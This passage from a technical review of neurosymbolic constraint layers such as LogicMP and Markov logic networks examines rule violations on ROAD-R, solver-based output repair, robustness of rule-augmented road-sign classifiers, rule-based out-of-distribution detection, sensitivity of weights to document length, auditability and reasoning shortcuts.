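*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured violations directly. It added 243 logical rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A network draws boxes around road users and traffic lights and gives each box a set of labels, chosen from 41 that cover the agent's type, actions and location.

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together, such as a red and a green light. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another example, that a traffic light cannot turn left. Two rules require a label to be present: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Most of the others connect an action to the agents that can perform it. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

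Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every annotated box. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people break it, and "nothing moves both towards and away from the car" because some faulty annotations broke it. The remaining rules permit 4,985,868 of the 2.2 trillion possible label sets, or about one in 440,000.

In tests of six video networks at cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, every network broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions at every cut-off, and the share reached 99% at 0.9. A typical prediction broke about two rules. All six networks sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green.

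Many of these violations may be missing labels rather than contradictory ones, such as red and green together. Raising the cut-off can only remove labels, so the rise to 99% must come from rules that require a label. An empty prediction breaks exactly two rules, the ones about agents and locations, which matches the typical number of violations. If a network gives 0.40 to "car", 0.35 to "medium vehicle" and 0.25 to "large vehicle", for example, a cut-off of one half leaves the box without any agent.

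Accuracy was a poor guide to how often a network broke the rules: RCGRU, one of the more accurate networks, broke more rules than the less accurate C2D. Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained the networks with three kinds of fuzzy-logic penalty. The best of these raised RCGRU's accuracy score from 30.8 to 31.8, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. LogicMP's gain of 1.3 F1 points on forms therefore does not show that its outputs break fewer rules, although a layer that acts at prediction time has a better chance of reducing violations than a training penalty does.

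ROAD-R would be a good test for a mean-field layer. A computer can list all nearly five million permitted label sets, so researchers could compare the layer's marginals with exact ones under hard rules. They could also count violations by type to separate contradictions from omissions.

### Repairing the output with a solver

A program can check the final answers and change them until they obey the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. The 243 rules were the hard clauses, and each predicted label, present or absent, was a soft clause. The solver returned the permitted label set that differed from the prediction in the fewest labels.

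No fast method is known for this problem in general, but with 41 labels the solver took at most about a millisecond. It removed every violation. The table shows the effect on accuracy, measured as average precision for boxes that overlap enough with the annotated ones.

| Network | No repair | Fewest changes | Changes weighted by reliability | Penalty in training and weighted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
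| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 28.16 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.98 |

Making the fewest label changes slightly lowered accuracy for all six networks, because this method ignores how confident the network is in each label. The weighted version penalizes a change more if the network usually predicts that label well and is confident about it in this case. It never lowered accuracy, but its gains over no repair are at most 0.2 points. Each figure is for the best of nine cut-offs, so the gains could come from that selection. The safer conclusion is that making the output obey every rule barely affected accuracy here.

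The guarantee holds only at the cut-off used for the repair. The program sets each changed score 0.001 above or below the cut-off. A label raised to 0.501 would disappear if a user later chose a cut-off of 0.6, and the output could then break a rule again.

### Repairing a division into blocks

Transitivity has a simpler repair. The program treats each token as a point and each "yes" as a line between two points. It then makes each connected component, meaning all the tokens linked by a chain of lines, into one block. On a 512-token form, this requires checking 130,816 pairs once. The result always places each token in exactly one block.

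Missing links do little harm, since a block stays whole as long as some chain of links still connects its tokens. But one wrong link merges two blocks, as in Datalog. If each block has ten tokens, the merge wrongly links 100 pairs of tokens.

The risk grows quickly with the length of the form. With 51 blocks of ten tokens, there are about 128,000 pairs of tokens from different blocks. If the network wrongly linked one in 1,000 of them, the result would be about 128 wrong links, enough to merge almost all the blocks into one if spread evenly over the form. Real errors tend to cluster between neighbouring blocks, which limits the damage, but a very low error rate on pairs can still ruin a page.

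A better repair would choose the division that overrules the least evidence. Suppose a wrong link between two ten-token blocks has a logit of 1, and the other 99 pairs between the blocks have logits of −3. Merging the blocks overrules evidence worth 297, while cutting the link overrules evidence worth 1. Finding the best division is called correlation clustering, and no fast exact method is known for it in general. A MaxSAT solver could handle it on short forms, but a 512-token form has 134 million groundings, compared with ROAD-R's 243 rules.

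Running LogicMP first can reduce the damage, since its messages may lower a wrong link's score below one half before the program forms the blocks. The repair then guarantees that the output obeys the rules. The repair step isn't differentiable, so training would only cover the steps up to the LogicMP layer's output.

### The dispute over independent outputs

A repaired answer obeys the rules but does not represent uncertainty. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that independent outputs cannot obey the traffic-light rule with certainty while giving each of the two colours a probability of one half.

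They also trained models that started with a 70% probability that both lamps were on, minimising the semantic loss, which rewards only obedience to the rule. Independent models always ended with one lamp off. Models with a separate probability for each of the four worlds reached many different mixtures of the permitted ones, though most put nearly all the probability on a single world. A more expressive model can therefore represent uncertainty, but training does not ensure that it will.

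Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trace the problem to the training data. They represented each lamp by a picture of a handwritten digit, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and used a separate network for each lamp. They labelled each pair of pictures only as obeying or breaking the rule. When the training set included pairs that broke the rule, the networks learned to identify the digits almost perfectly. When it included only permitted pairs, as in the loss that van Krieken and colleagues studied, the networks predicted "both off" for every pair, even two 1s.

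They also trained a single softmax over the four worlds on both kinds of pairs. This model was more expressive than the independent one but did worse, because it assigned all permitted pairs to the same arbitrary world. The label "permitted" did not specify which permitted world a pair showed, and the model's structure did not separate the two lamps.

The reply shows that a model can learn despite independence, and that examples of violations matter. But its digits are easy to read, so the correct belief about each picture is nearly certain, and the experiment does not test cases like the blurred light, where the correct belief is split. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires themselves grant that independent choices cannot represent every distribution in a language with a finite vocabulary, but they argue that this limit does not apply to full programming languages such as DeepProbLog.

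Marra and colleagues explain that rules in such a language can create dependence through a shared cause. For example, one coin flip could decide which lamp is on. They conclude that the results on independence remain relevant exactly where a model imposes independence. The debate is still open. A later paper by van Krieken and others, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), cites the reply and examines the link between independence and reasoning shortcuts, where a model satisfies the rule using the wrong concepts.

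### What the dispute means for a mean-field layer

LogicMP's joint distribution is not independent, so the limit on what independent outputs can represent does not apply to it. With a hard rule, the joint distribution is the network's independent distribution restricted to the worlds the rule permits. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that such a restriction can represent an even split. For example, with logits of 3 for both lamps, the restricted distribution gives 49% to each colour and 2% to neither.

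But LogicMP's output is a product of marginals, so the theorem applies. If the output keeps each lamp's probability of being on at 0.5, it implies a 25% chance that both are on. Adding the coin flip as a shared cause does not help, because mean-field inference would treat it as independent of the lamps too.

The arguments about training apply less directly. On forms, the network learns from correct answers for every pair, not from a label for whether the rule holds, so it sees which pairs belong together and which do not. Neither side's experiment closely resembles this. Distillation on graphs is closer to the setting that Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires warn about, because the network has no labels for the queried relation and training pushes it towards satisfying the rules without any examples of violations.

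For labels that exclude each other, a developer can avoid the problem by making them values of a single atom. An atom with the values "red", "green" and "neither" can give red and green equal probability and never produce both. LogicMP accepts such atoms, and they could replace many of ROAD-R's 214 exclusion rules. Transitivity has no equally simple substitute. On a smudged form, it may be unclear whether "25" belongs with the word before it or the word after it, but certain that it belongs with exactly one of them. LogicMP can then report 0.5 for each pair, and the user cannot tell from those two numbers that exactly one of the links is right.

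## Whether rules make a model steadier on unfamiliar or altered inputs

A model that can read forms from ordinary scans may later receive bad photocopies, new layouts or much longer documents. Xu and colleagues report no tests of LogicMP under such changes, so the evidence must come from other uses of Markov logic. Most of it concerns images, where several classifiers run on the same image and rules connect their outputs.

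### Road signs under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether rules can protect a road-sign classifier. The system, KEMLP, adds detectors for the colour, shape and content of a sign. Some rules specify what a sign must have. For example, every stop sign is an octagon, so a missing octagon counts against the label "stop sign". Other rules specify what is enough to identify a sign, so detecting a feature that only stop signs have counts in favour of that label.

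Suppose the main classifier outputs "stop sign" with a weight of 2, the detector finds no octagon, and the octagon rule has a weight of 3. "Stop sign" then scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 3, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.27. Without the rule, the probability would be 0.88.

Inference is easy here because the detectors' answers are fixed and only one atom is unknown. For a yes-or-no question, the logit of the final answer is a weighted sum of the classifiers' answers, which makes KEMLP a form of logistic regression. The rules determine which detectors count and in which direction, and training sets the weights.

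The table shows accuracy on 12 types of German road sign after attacks that change each pixel by at most a given number of brightness levels. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains a classifier on attacked images.

| Main classifier | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 67.3% | 43.1% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary, with KEMLP | 98.3% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 48.9% | 26.1% |
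| Adversarially trained | 84.5% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained, with KEMLP | 94.7% | 91.6% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 32.6% |

At 8 levels, KEMLP protects the ordinary classifier about as well as this adversarial training does and reduces accuracy on normal images far less. At 16 levels, adversarial training does better, and combining it with KEMLP does better still. In a separate test with physical attacks on stop signs, KEMLP raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. Every accuracy in that test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests the test used only about 40 altered images.

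KEMLP's gains are smaller against natural damage than against attacks. It raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 78.1% in fog, from 85.5% to 89.6% under changed brightness and from 57.6% to 72.4% under changed contrast. One possible reason is that fog hides a stop sign's octagon as well as its lettering, whereas an attack designed for one classifier may not affect the others.

The attacks in the table used full knowledge of the main classifier but did not target the detectors. Gürel and colleagues also attacked an imitation of the whole system, but an attacker with full access to every detector could try to fool them all at once. Their theory has the same gap, since it assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent once the true label is known. In a simple case, the main classifier is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. With n detectors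 for each direction of rule, the average accuracy over both kinds of image is then at least

1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

where α is the probability that a detector gives its evidence when it should and ε the probability that it does so when it shouldn't. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, five detectors in each direction guarantee 92% and ten guarantee 99%. A single alteration that fools all the detectors together makes the formula inapplicable. Even where it applies, it says nothing about any particular image.

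### From a bound on each classifier to a bound on the answer

A robustness certificate proves that no alteration up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular image. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) derive such certificates in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* for classifiers whose scores feed a Markov logic network, the same arrangement as in LogicMP.

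They start with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most C, a smoothed probability g must stay between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Distance here means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

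Consider a picture of a road sign, to which one classifier gives a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and another gives 0.1 for "animal". With C equal to σ, an attacker could raise these to at most 0.56 and 0.39. The cat classifier has no certificate by itself, because 0.56 is above one half. Now add the hard rule that every cat is an animal. If p₁ is the probability of "cat" and p₂ that of "animal", the marginal of "cat" becomes

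p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + 1 − p₁)

Within the bounds this is never more than 0.33, so "not a cat" has a certificate even if the attacker targets both classifiers.

With many classifiers, the worst case is harder to find. A marginal is the total weight of some worlds divided by the total weight of all of them, so dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives a valid but loose upper bound. In the cat example this bound is 0.81, because it combines high classifier probabilities in the numerator with low ones in the denominator. Yang and colleagues add matching correction terms to the logarithms of both totals. The corrections cancel when the two totals use the same probabilities, so the bound is valid for corrections of any size, and they search for the size that makes it tightest. In the example, corrections applied to the logits lower the bound to exactly 0.33.

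A rule can also remove a certificate. Suppose the picture shows a real cat, the classifiers give 0.8 for "cat" and 0.9 for "animal", and C is three quarters of σ. The cat classifier's output alone cannot fall below 0.54, so it has a certificate, but with the rule the marginal could fall to 0.45. Because this rule can only lower the probability of "cat", it helps prevent false "cat" predictions but makes real cats easier to miss. KEMLP addresses this problem by using rules in both directions.

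Yang and colleagues tested the method on PrimateNet, which contains images of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 classifiers, one for each kind and one for each of seven groups such as "ape", and linked them with rules about which categories contain or exclude others. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25.

| Largest alteration (C) | Classifiers attacked | Certified correct, no rules | Certified correct, with rules | Certified but wrong, with rules |
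|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 20.2% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% |

The figures without rules barely change with the number of classifiers attacked, which suggests that they always describe a classifier under attack. In the 10% rows, the model with rules can therefore use more than 20 untouched classifiers that the baseline lacks. The 50% rows are a fairer test, and there the rules add 8 to 14 points.

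The last column shows the share of answers that were certified as stable but wrong, calculated by subtracting the share of correct certified answers from the share of all certified answers. It is zero without rules and up to a tenth with them.

A second experiment extracted share prices from news articles, with rules requiring the prices on two days to agree with the reported direction and percentage of the change. The attack lowered the classifiers' confidence directly, so the experiment did not measure how much an attacker would have to change the text. When the attack lowered every top confidence by 0.5, 100% of answers were certified correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. For a reduction of 0.9, the shares were 58.8% and 38.4%. The 94.7% figure is puzzling because the reported accuracy without rules or an attack is only 91.3%, and an answer certified correct must also be correct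 when nobody attacks. The two figures therefore cannot measure the same thing.

All these certificates assume exact inference. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of a Markov logic network is at least as hard as estimating its marginals, which rules out a general method for transitivity on long forms. A certificate for exact marginals would not cover LogicMP's approximate ones either. At high rule weights, a small change in the scores could make the mean-field updates converge to a different solution. *CARE* (2022) pursues certified robustness with variational inference, which includes mean-field inference. One option for LogicMP is to treat the network and its LogicMP layer as a single classifier and apply randomised smoothing to it. This doesn't need exact marginals, but it requires running the classifier many times for every form.

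### Broken rules as an alarm

A system that can recognise an unfamiliar input may not need to answer it correctly. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) treats broken rules as evidence that an input is unfamiliar. For road signs, separate networks predict the class, colour and shape, and each of the 43 classes has a rule such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal".

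The alarm score is minus the total weight of the rules that the predictions satisfy. Less probable predictions under the Markov logic network get higher scores, and computing the score does not require the normalizing constant Z, which is the same for every input. Training chooses weights that make the normal images probable. The stop-sign rule gets a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the alarm score by that amount and makes a combination of predictions about 130 times less probable. A user can trace the alarm back to that rule.

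Other detectors look for unusual patterns inside the network. Kirchheim and Ortmeier convert such a detector's score into the share of normal inputs that look at least as unusual, then multiply that share by the rule score. Since the rule score is normally negative, a very small share brings the product close to zero, which counts as a strong alarm.

The faces in their second dataset, CelebA, come with labels such as "young" and "grey hair" but no obvious rules. A program therefore tried 702 candidate rules one after another and kept the five that each improved detection on a validation set by at least one percentage point. One of them, that people who are not male have no beard, is plausible. Another, that people wearing heavy make-up have grey hair, makes little sense. However, weights can be negative, and a negative weight would turn this rule into evidence that people wearing heavy make-up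 do not have grey hair.

The table shows how well the detectors separated normal images from unfamiliar ones, which included landscapes, nature photographs and random noise. The ranking score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a normal one. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

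| Detector | Signs: ranking | Signs: false alarms | Faces: ranking | Faces: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% | 51.1% | 91.6% |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 41.6% |
| Ensemble of networks | 99.8% | 0.9% | 83.4% | 43.1% |
| Ensemble with weighted rules | 99.9% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 24.8% |
| Distance from known classes | 99.2% | 1.9% | 95.1% | 17.8% |
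| Distance with weighted rules | 99.7% | 1.2% | 96.0% | 14.2% |

Weighted rules improved both of the other detectors on both datasets. On faces, weighted rules did much better than strict ones, as expected when rules have exceptions. On signs, the weights made almost no difference, because each rule applies to one class and a sign has only one predicted class. An image can therefore break at most one rule, so the alarm is nearly a yes-or-no signal.

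For a yes-or-no signal, a ranking score of 86.2% means that the share of unfamiliar images that break a rule is about 72 points higher than the share of normal ones. Roughly a quarter of the unfamiliar images must therefore satisfy every rule. Catching 95% of them would require flagging images that break no rule, which include nearly all normal signs. An unknown type of sign could also satisfy every rule if it had the colour and shape of a known one. Transitivity would likewise be satisfied if the form reader could not make out a page and answered "no" throughout.

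The alarm also depends on the networks making different mistakes. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier gave the class, colour and shape predictions a shared encoder, the ranking score of the weighted rules on signs fell from 86.2% to 53.6%, almost chance. Adding the rules to the ensemble then made detection slightly worse. When a strange object is misclassified as a stop sign, a shared encoder may also lead to predictions of red and octagonal, which satisfy the rules and raise no alarm. LogicMP's form reader may have the same weakness, because it computes all its pair scores from one LayoutLM encoder and its rule can only correct an error that other scores contradict.

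### The same weight on a longer document

A form's length can also make it unfamiliar to the model, because the same rule weight acts on each pair of tokens through about 150 groundings on a 50-token form and about 1,500 on a 500-token form.

Suppose "February" and "1998" belong to a block of ten tokens, and the network gives their link a probability of 0.4. It gives 0.9 to every other pair within the block and 0.01 to every pair that crosses into another block. Let w be the rule weight. Each of the eight other tokens in the block adds 0.81w to the link's logit because it might be linked to both words, and subtracts 0.09w for each of the two ways it might be linked to only one, for a net effect of +0.63w. For a token outside the block, the same calculation gives −0.0197w.

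| | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| From the 8 other tokens in the block | +5.04w | +5.04w |
| From tokens outside the block | −0.79w | −9.65w |
| Total change in the logit | +4.25w | −4.61w |
| Probability of the link after one update, w = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The network's scores are the same in both columns, but the rule repairs the link on the short form and breaks it on the long one. Each of the hundreds of distant tokens counts slightly against the link, and together they outweigh the eight tokens with real evidence.

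This sensitivity to length also has causes other than mean-field inference. *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* (Koponen, 2025) studies exact distributions as the number of objects grows, in models whose weights are powers of 2 instead of e and which have no neural network scores. In one example, each ordered pair of objects that are both coloured or both uncoloured doubles a world's weight. As objects are added, this mild preference about pairs becomes nearly a hard constraint on the whole set. The probability that all the objects are coloured or all are uncoloured is already 0.93 with four objects and 0.98 with five.

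If transitivity with weight w is the only rule and there are n objects, her theorem implies that almost certainly at most n²/w of the n³ groundings are violated, a share of at most 1/(wn). For a weight of 1, this bound is 2% with 50 objects and 0.2% with 500, whereas random links would violate about 12.5%. The groundings grow with the cube of n but the atoms only with its square, so even a tiny weight keeps the violated share small when n is large enough. The same argument works with network scores included, provided they stay within a fixed range, because their total also grows only with the square of n.

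Some violations can remain even when their share is small. Koponen considers the rule that no object is linked to all members of a group of two or more others. If the domain size is fixed, raising the weight still turns this rule into a hard constraint, but at any fixed weight the probability that every grounding holds tends to 0 as the domain grows. A weight that prevents all violations on short documents may therefore not do so on long ones.

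Several researchers have proposed making the weight depend on domain size. Koponen describes two such schemes, adaptive and domain-size-aware Markov logic networks. In the examples their inventors studied, the original weight still affects the probability of a chosen atom as the domain grows. Later work found another atom in one of these examples whose probability still loses all dependence on the weight. No known rescaling works for every rule, and some rules don't need one. For certain models with a single property, the unscaled weights determine what share of a large population has that property.

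For transitivity, the obvious scheme is to divide the weight by the number of tokens, so that a weight of 0.5 on the 50-token form becomes 0.05 on the 500-token form. The example link's logit then changes by −0.23 instead of −2.3, which stops the rule from overwhelming the network. The rule still lowers the logit, however, because the eight helpful tokens also count a tenth as much, and no positive weight can make the total positive. More confident scores for distant tokens can make it positive. If pairs that cross between blocks scored 0.001 instead of 0.01, the total on the long form would be +4.06w, almost the same as on the short one.

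## What an auditor can read, change and verify

Anyone with access to a LogicMP layer can divide a rule's weight by the number of tokens, because the weight is a single visible number. An auditor can also read the rule and, for any input, list the message that each grounding sends to each atom. However, the network below the layer computes a score for each pair of tokens from vectors whose entries have no individual meaning, so the rules cannot explain how it produced that score.

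### Tracing a changed answer

Suppose the form prints the label "Date" in front of "February 25, 1998". The label belongs in a question block of its own. The network gives 0.9 to each pair of neighbouring tokens in the date, 0.4 to "February" and "1998", 0.3 to "Date" and "February", and 0.1 to the other two pairs. Transitivity has a weight of 2. Xu and colleagues define a message for every grounding, so the change in the link between "February" and "1998" after one update splits into six parts (leaving out groundings that repeat a token):

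| Grounding | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| C(February, 25) ∧ C(25, 1998) ⇒ C(February, 1998) | +1.62 |
| C(February, Date) ∧ C(Date, 1998) ⇒ C(February, 1998) | +0.06 |
| C(February, 1998) ∧ C(1998, 25) ⇒ C(February, 25) | −0.18 |
| C(25, February) ∧ C(February, 1998) ⇒ C(25, 1998) | −0.18 |
| C(February, 1998) ∧ C(1998, Date) ⇒ C(February, Date) | −0.14 |
| C(Date, February) ∧ C(February, 1998) ⇒ C(Date, 1998) | −0.54 |

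The logit rises by 0.64, from −0.41 to 0.23, and the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.56. The grounding that runs through "25" changes the answer from no to yes. Without it, the probability would have fallen to 0.20. The largest negative contribution to the logit comes from the probability the network assigns to "Date" and "February" belonging together.

This accounting is exact for a single update. After five updates, the last messages depend on marginals that earlier messages have changed. On a 512-token form, each link receives about 1,500 messages per update, and each message depends on two other marginals. Tracing those marginals back one more update adds about 4.7 million messages. An auditor can still remove one grounding and rerun the layer, but can't read the whole history.

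A short list of the largest messages can also mislead. In the 500-token example from the previous section, the eight largest messages all supported a correct link, but many small messages against it outweighed them, and the rule broke the link. An explanation that showed only the top eight groundings would include only evidence for keeping the link.

### What a weight means

A rule's weight is not a measure of how often the rule holds. In the one-person model of smoking and cancer from Domingos and Lowd, the rule has no influence at a weight of zero, but it still holds with probability 0.75 because three of the four possible worlds satisfy it.

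A weight of 2.2 on the rule "smoking implies cancer" makes a smoker nine times as likely to have cancer as not, a probability of 0.9. But the rule itself holds with probability 0.96, because it also holds for everyone who doesn't smoke. For the rule to hold with probability 0.9, its weight would have to be only 1.1. Neither conversion between weight and probability is valid once other rules mention smoking or cancer.

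The weights of overlapping rules depend on each other. Suppose 90% of smokers have cancer, whether or not they drink, and a model contains two rules: "smokers have cancer" and "smokers who drink have cancer". Training would give the broader rule a weight of 2.2 and the narrower one a weight of 0, although both describe the data equally well. If the broader rule were deleted and the model retrained, the narrower one would get a weight of 2.2. A rule with a weight of zero may therefore be redundant rather than false.

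If two rules are equivalent, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, so the data cannot determine the individual weights. A developer could include two equivalent rules for a form by accident, because the version of transitivity in LogicMP's published instructions is equivalent to the usual one if C is symmetric. The developer might then find weights of 0.1 and 0.3 in one training run and 0.3 and 0.1 in the next. An auditor who halved the first weight would weaken the constraint by different amounts in the two models, although the models had made identical predictions before the edit.

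### Does an edit do what the editor expects?

Edits spread through shared atoms. If a user sets "Date" and "February" as certainly in different blocks, the probability of a link between "February" and "1998" rises from 0.56 to 0.66 after one update, even though the edit did not involve "1998". This is reasonable because the edit removes the main reason against the link. On a longer form, a user would have trouble predicting all such effects.

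There is little direct evidence about edits. In the clearest result for LogicMP, adding the list rule helped mostly on sentences with lists, as intended. Xu and colleagues do not report changing a weight or removing a rule after training.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier used rule violations to detect unfamiliar road signs and measured detection as they added rules. Detection improved steadily, and some rules, notably the stop-sign rule, helped much more than others. This shows that the rules affect the result, but average detection does not show whether each rule changed the decisions it applies to.

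They also say that people can adjust individual weights by hand and that such changes have an intuitive interpretation, but they report no test of this. The intuitive interpretation is doubtful for some of the rules their program learned from photographs of faces, because an editor can read every rule without knowing what changing one would break. One rule is that everyone is young. When the search had no penalty for extra rules, it kept 40 and overfitted. The rules also depended on which unfamiliar images the search used. Rules chosen with most image collections improved detection on the others, but rules chosen with random noise generally did not.

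A proper test would select a rule, state beforehand which predictions an edit to it should change and in which direction, and then measure the changes in those predictions and in others. The rule would have to still be in the layer, since nobody can edit a rule that distillation has spread through the network's parameters.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Even a well-behaved edit depends on the predicates meaning what their names suggest. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model gets the right final answers and obeys the rules, but its predicates mean something else. The driving system that treats pedestrians as red lights is one example. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that its explanations would also be wrong, because it would report stopping for a red light when there was only a pedestrian on the road.

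Their standard illustration is adding handwritten digits. A network reads each digit, a rule adds the two readings, and training checks only the sum. Suppose the training set has two examples: a picture of 4 and a picture of 5, with the sum 9, and a picture of 3 and a picture of 2, with the sum 5. The intended reading works. So does this one:

| Digit in the picture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
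| Network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the training loss is zero. For the new pair 4 and 2, the model outputs 7 instead of 6.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training set, of which one is correct and 59 are shortcuts. Adding the example 4 + 3 = 7 leaves six readings, and adding 4 + 4 = 8 as well leaves only the correct one. More data helps here only if the new sums relate the digits in new ways, so another thousand pictures of 4 + 5 would not rule out any readings.

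Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turn this into a general formula. It counts every mapping from true concepts to predicted concepts for which the rules still give the correct label on every training example:

number of solutions = Σ_α 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data }

Here g is a set of true concepts, α is a possible mapping, and β is the label that the rules derive. Every solution except the intended one is a shortcut.

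Shortcuts can exist even if the training data cover every case. In one task, the label says whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. There are eight possible inputs, and each can be mapped to any of the four bit combinations that give its label, so 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings fit perfectly. If the same small network must process each bit separately, only the correct mapping remains, because flipping all three bits would give the wrong label.

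The experimental results agree with the count. The 2023 study trained three types of system until each had 30 models with nearly perfect likelihood: DeepProbLog (which computes exact probabilities with logic programs), the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks. On the three-bit task, all the models learned a shortcut. On digit addition with every combination of digits in the training data, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the semantic loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models learned one. Reading each digit separately reduced all of these figures to zero.

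It no longer did so when the training data left out most pairs of digits. When the data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs and never combined an even digit with an odd one, the semantic loss reached an F1 of 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits. This model would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used similar pairs and measured only accuracy on the sums.

The same study included real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset, with four possible actions and 21 concepts such as "obstacle" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. The rules guaranteed that its outputs were consistent with each other, but an auditor would have learned little about the road from the concepts.

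#### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies need extra information. The table gives results for DeepProbLog, mainly from the 2023 study. The last row comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which used rsbench, a suite of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts.

| Remedy | Cost or condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Annotation | Driving: concepts 39.4% → 60.5%, actions 71.4% → 68.2% |
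| Train on several tasks that share concepts | More labels and rules | Digits: 0% with sums, 38% with products, 99.8% with both |
| Read each object separately | Concepts must be independent | Removes shortcuts if all combinations are present, but not on the 16 pairs |
| Reconstruct the input from the concepts | A second network, hard to train on complex images | No improvement alone on the 16 pairs |
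| Reward using all concept values equally often | Unsuitable if some values are rare | Driving: concepts 39.4% → 48.1% |
| Compare inputs with labelled examples | One label per concept, and inputs that form clear clusters | Even and odd digits: 4% → 96%; shapes and colours: 25% → 94% |

The impressive figures for labelled examples come from synthetic tasks, and one picture of a 7 may represent other 7s much better than one picture of an obstacle represents other obstacles. Combining remedies often worked better than using one alone. On the 16 pairs, labelling some concepts left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1%, but adding the reward for using all digits raised it to 88%.

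Checking for shortcuts by analysing the rules is hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The paper also shows that ruling out swaps between two concepts is not enough, because longer cycles can remain, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1.

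An auditor with labelled data can more simply check the network's answers for a predicate on 59 randomly chosen examples. If all 59 are right, the error rate is probably below 5%, since a network with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in 20. A rare predicate needs a separate sample of cases where it is true, because otherwise a network that always answers "no" could pass.

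LogicMP's form reader is fairly well protected against reasoning shortcuts because it has a label for every pair of tokens. The graph experiments are more exposed because they have no labels for the queried relation. For example, if every rule treated "adviser" and "temporary adviser" alike, the model could swap the two without penalty. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also describes a cruder failure, in which a model satisfies the constraints trivially without learning any useful concept, like a form reader that answers "no" for every pair of tokens.

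Shortcuts matter when someone reads the concepts as an explanation, uses them with a new rule, or tries to prove something about them. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that shortcuts do not change the accuracy of the final labels or affect guarantees that those labels obey the rules.

### What can be proved

An auditor can verify some properties of a constraint layer without inspecting the network, because they hold whatever the network does. In LogicMP, every message is a product of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. On a form with N tokens, transitivity can therefore raise a link's logit by at most w(N − 2) and lower it by at most 2w(N − 2), again leaving out groundings that repeat a token. With 512 tokens and a weight of 0.01, these limits are 5.1 and 10.2. If the network gives a link a logit above 10.2, no combination of other scores can make it negative.

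Proving something about actual pages requires bounds on the network's scores as well. Suppose a verification program has shown that, for every permitted change to a page, the logits of x and y in the three-atom example stay above 1.5 and that of z above −1.2. With a rule weight of 2, one update gives z a logit of at least

−1.2 + 2 × 0.82² ≈ 0.14

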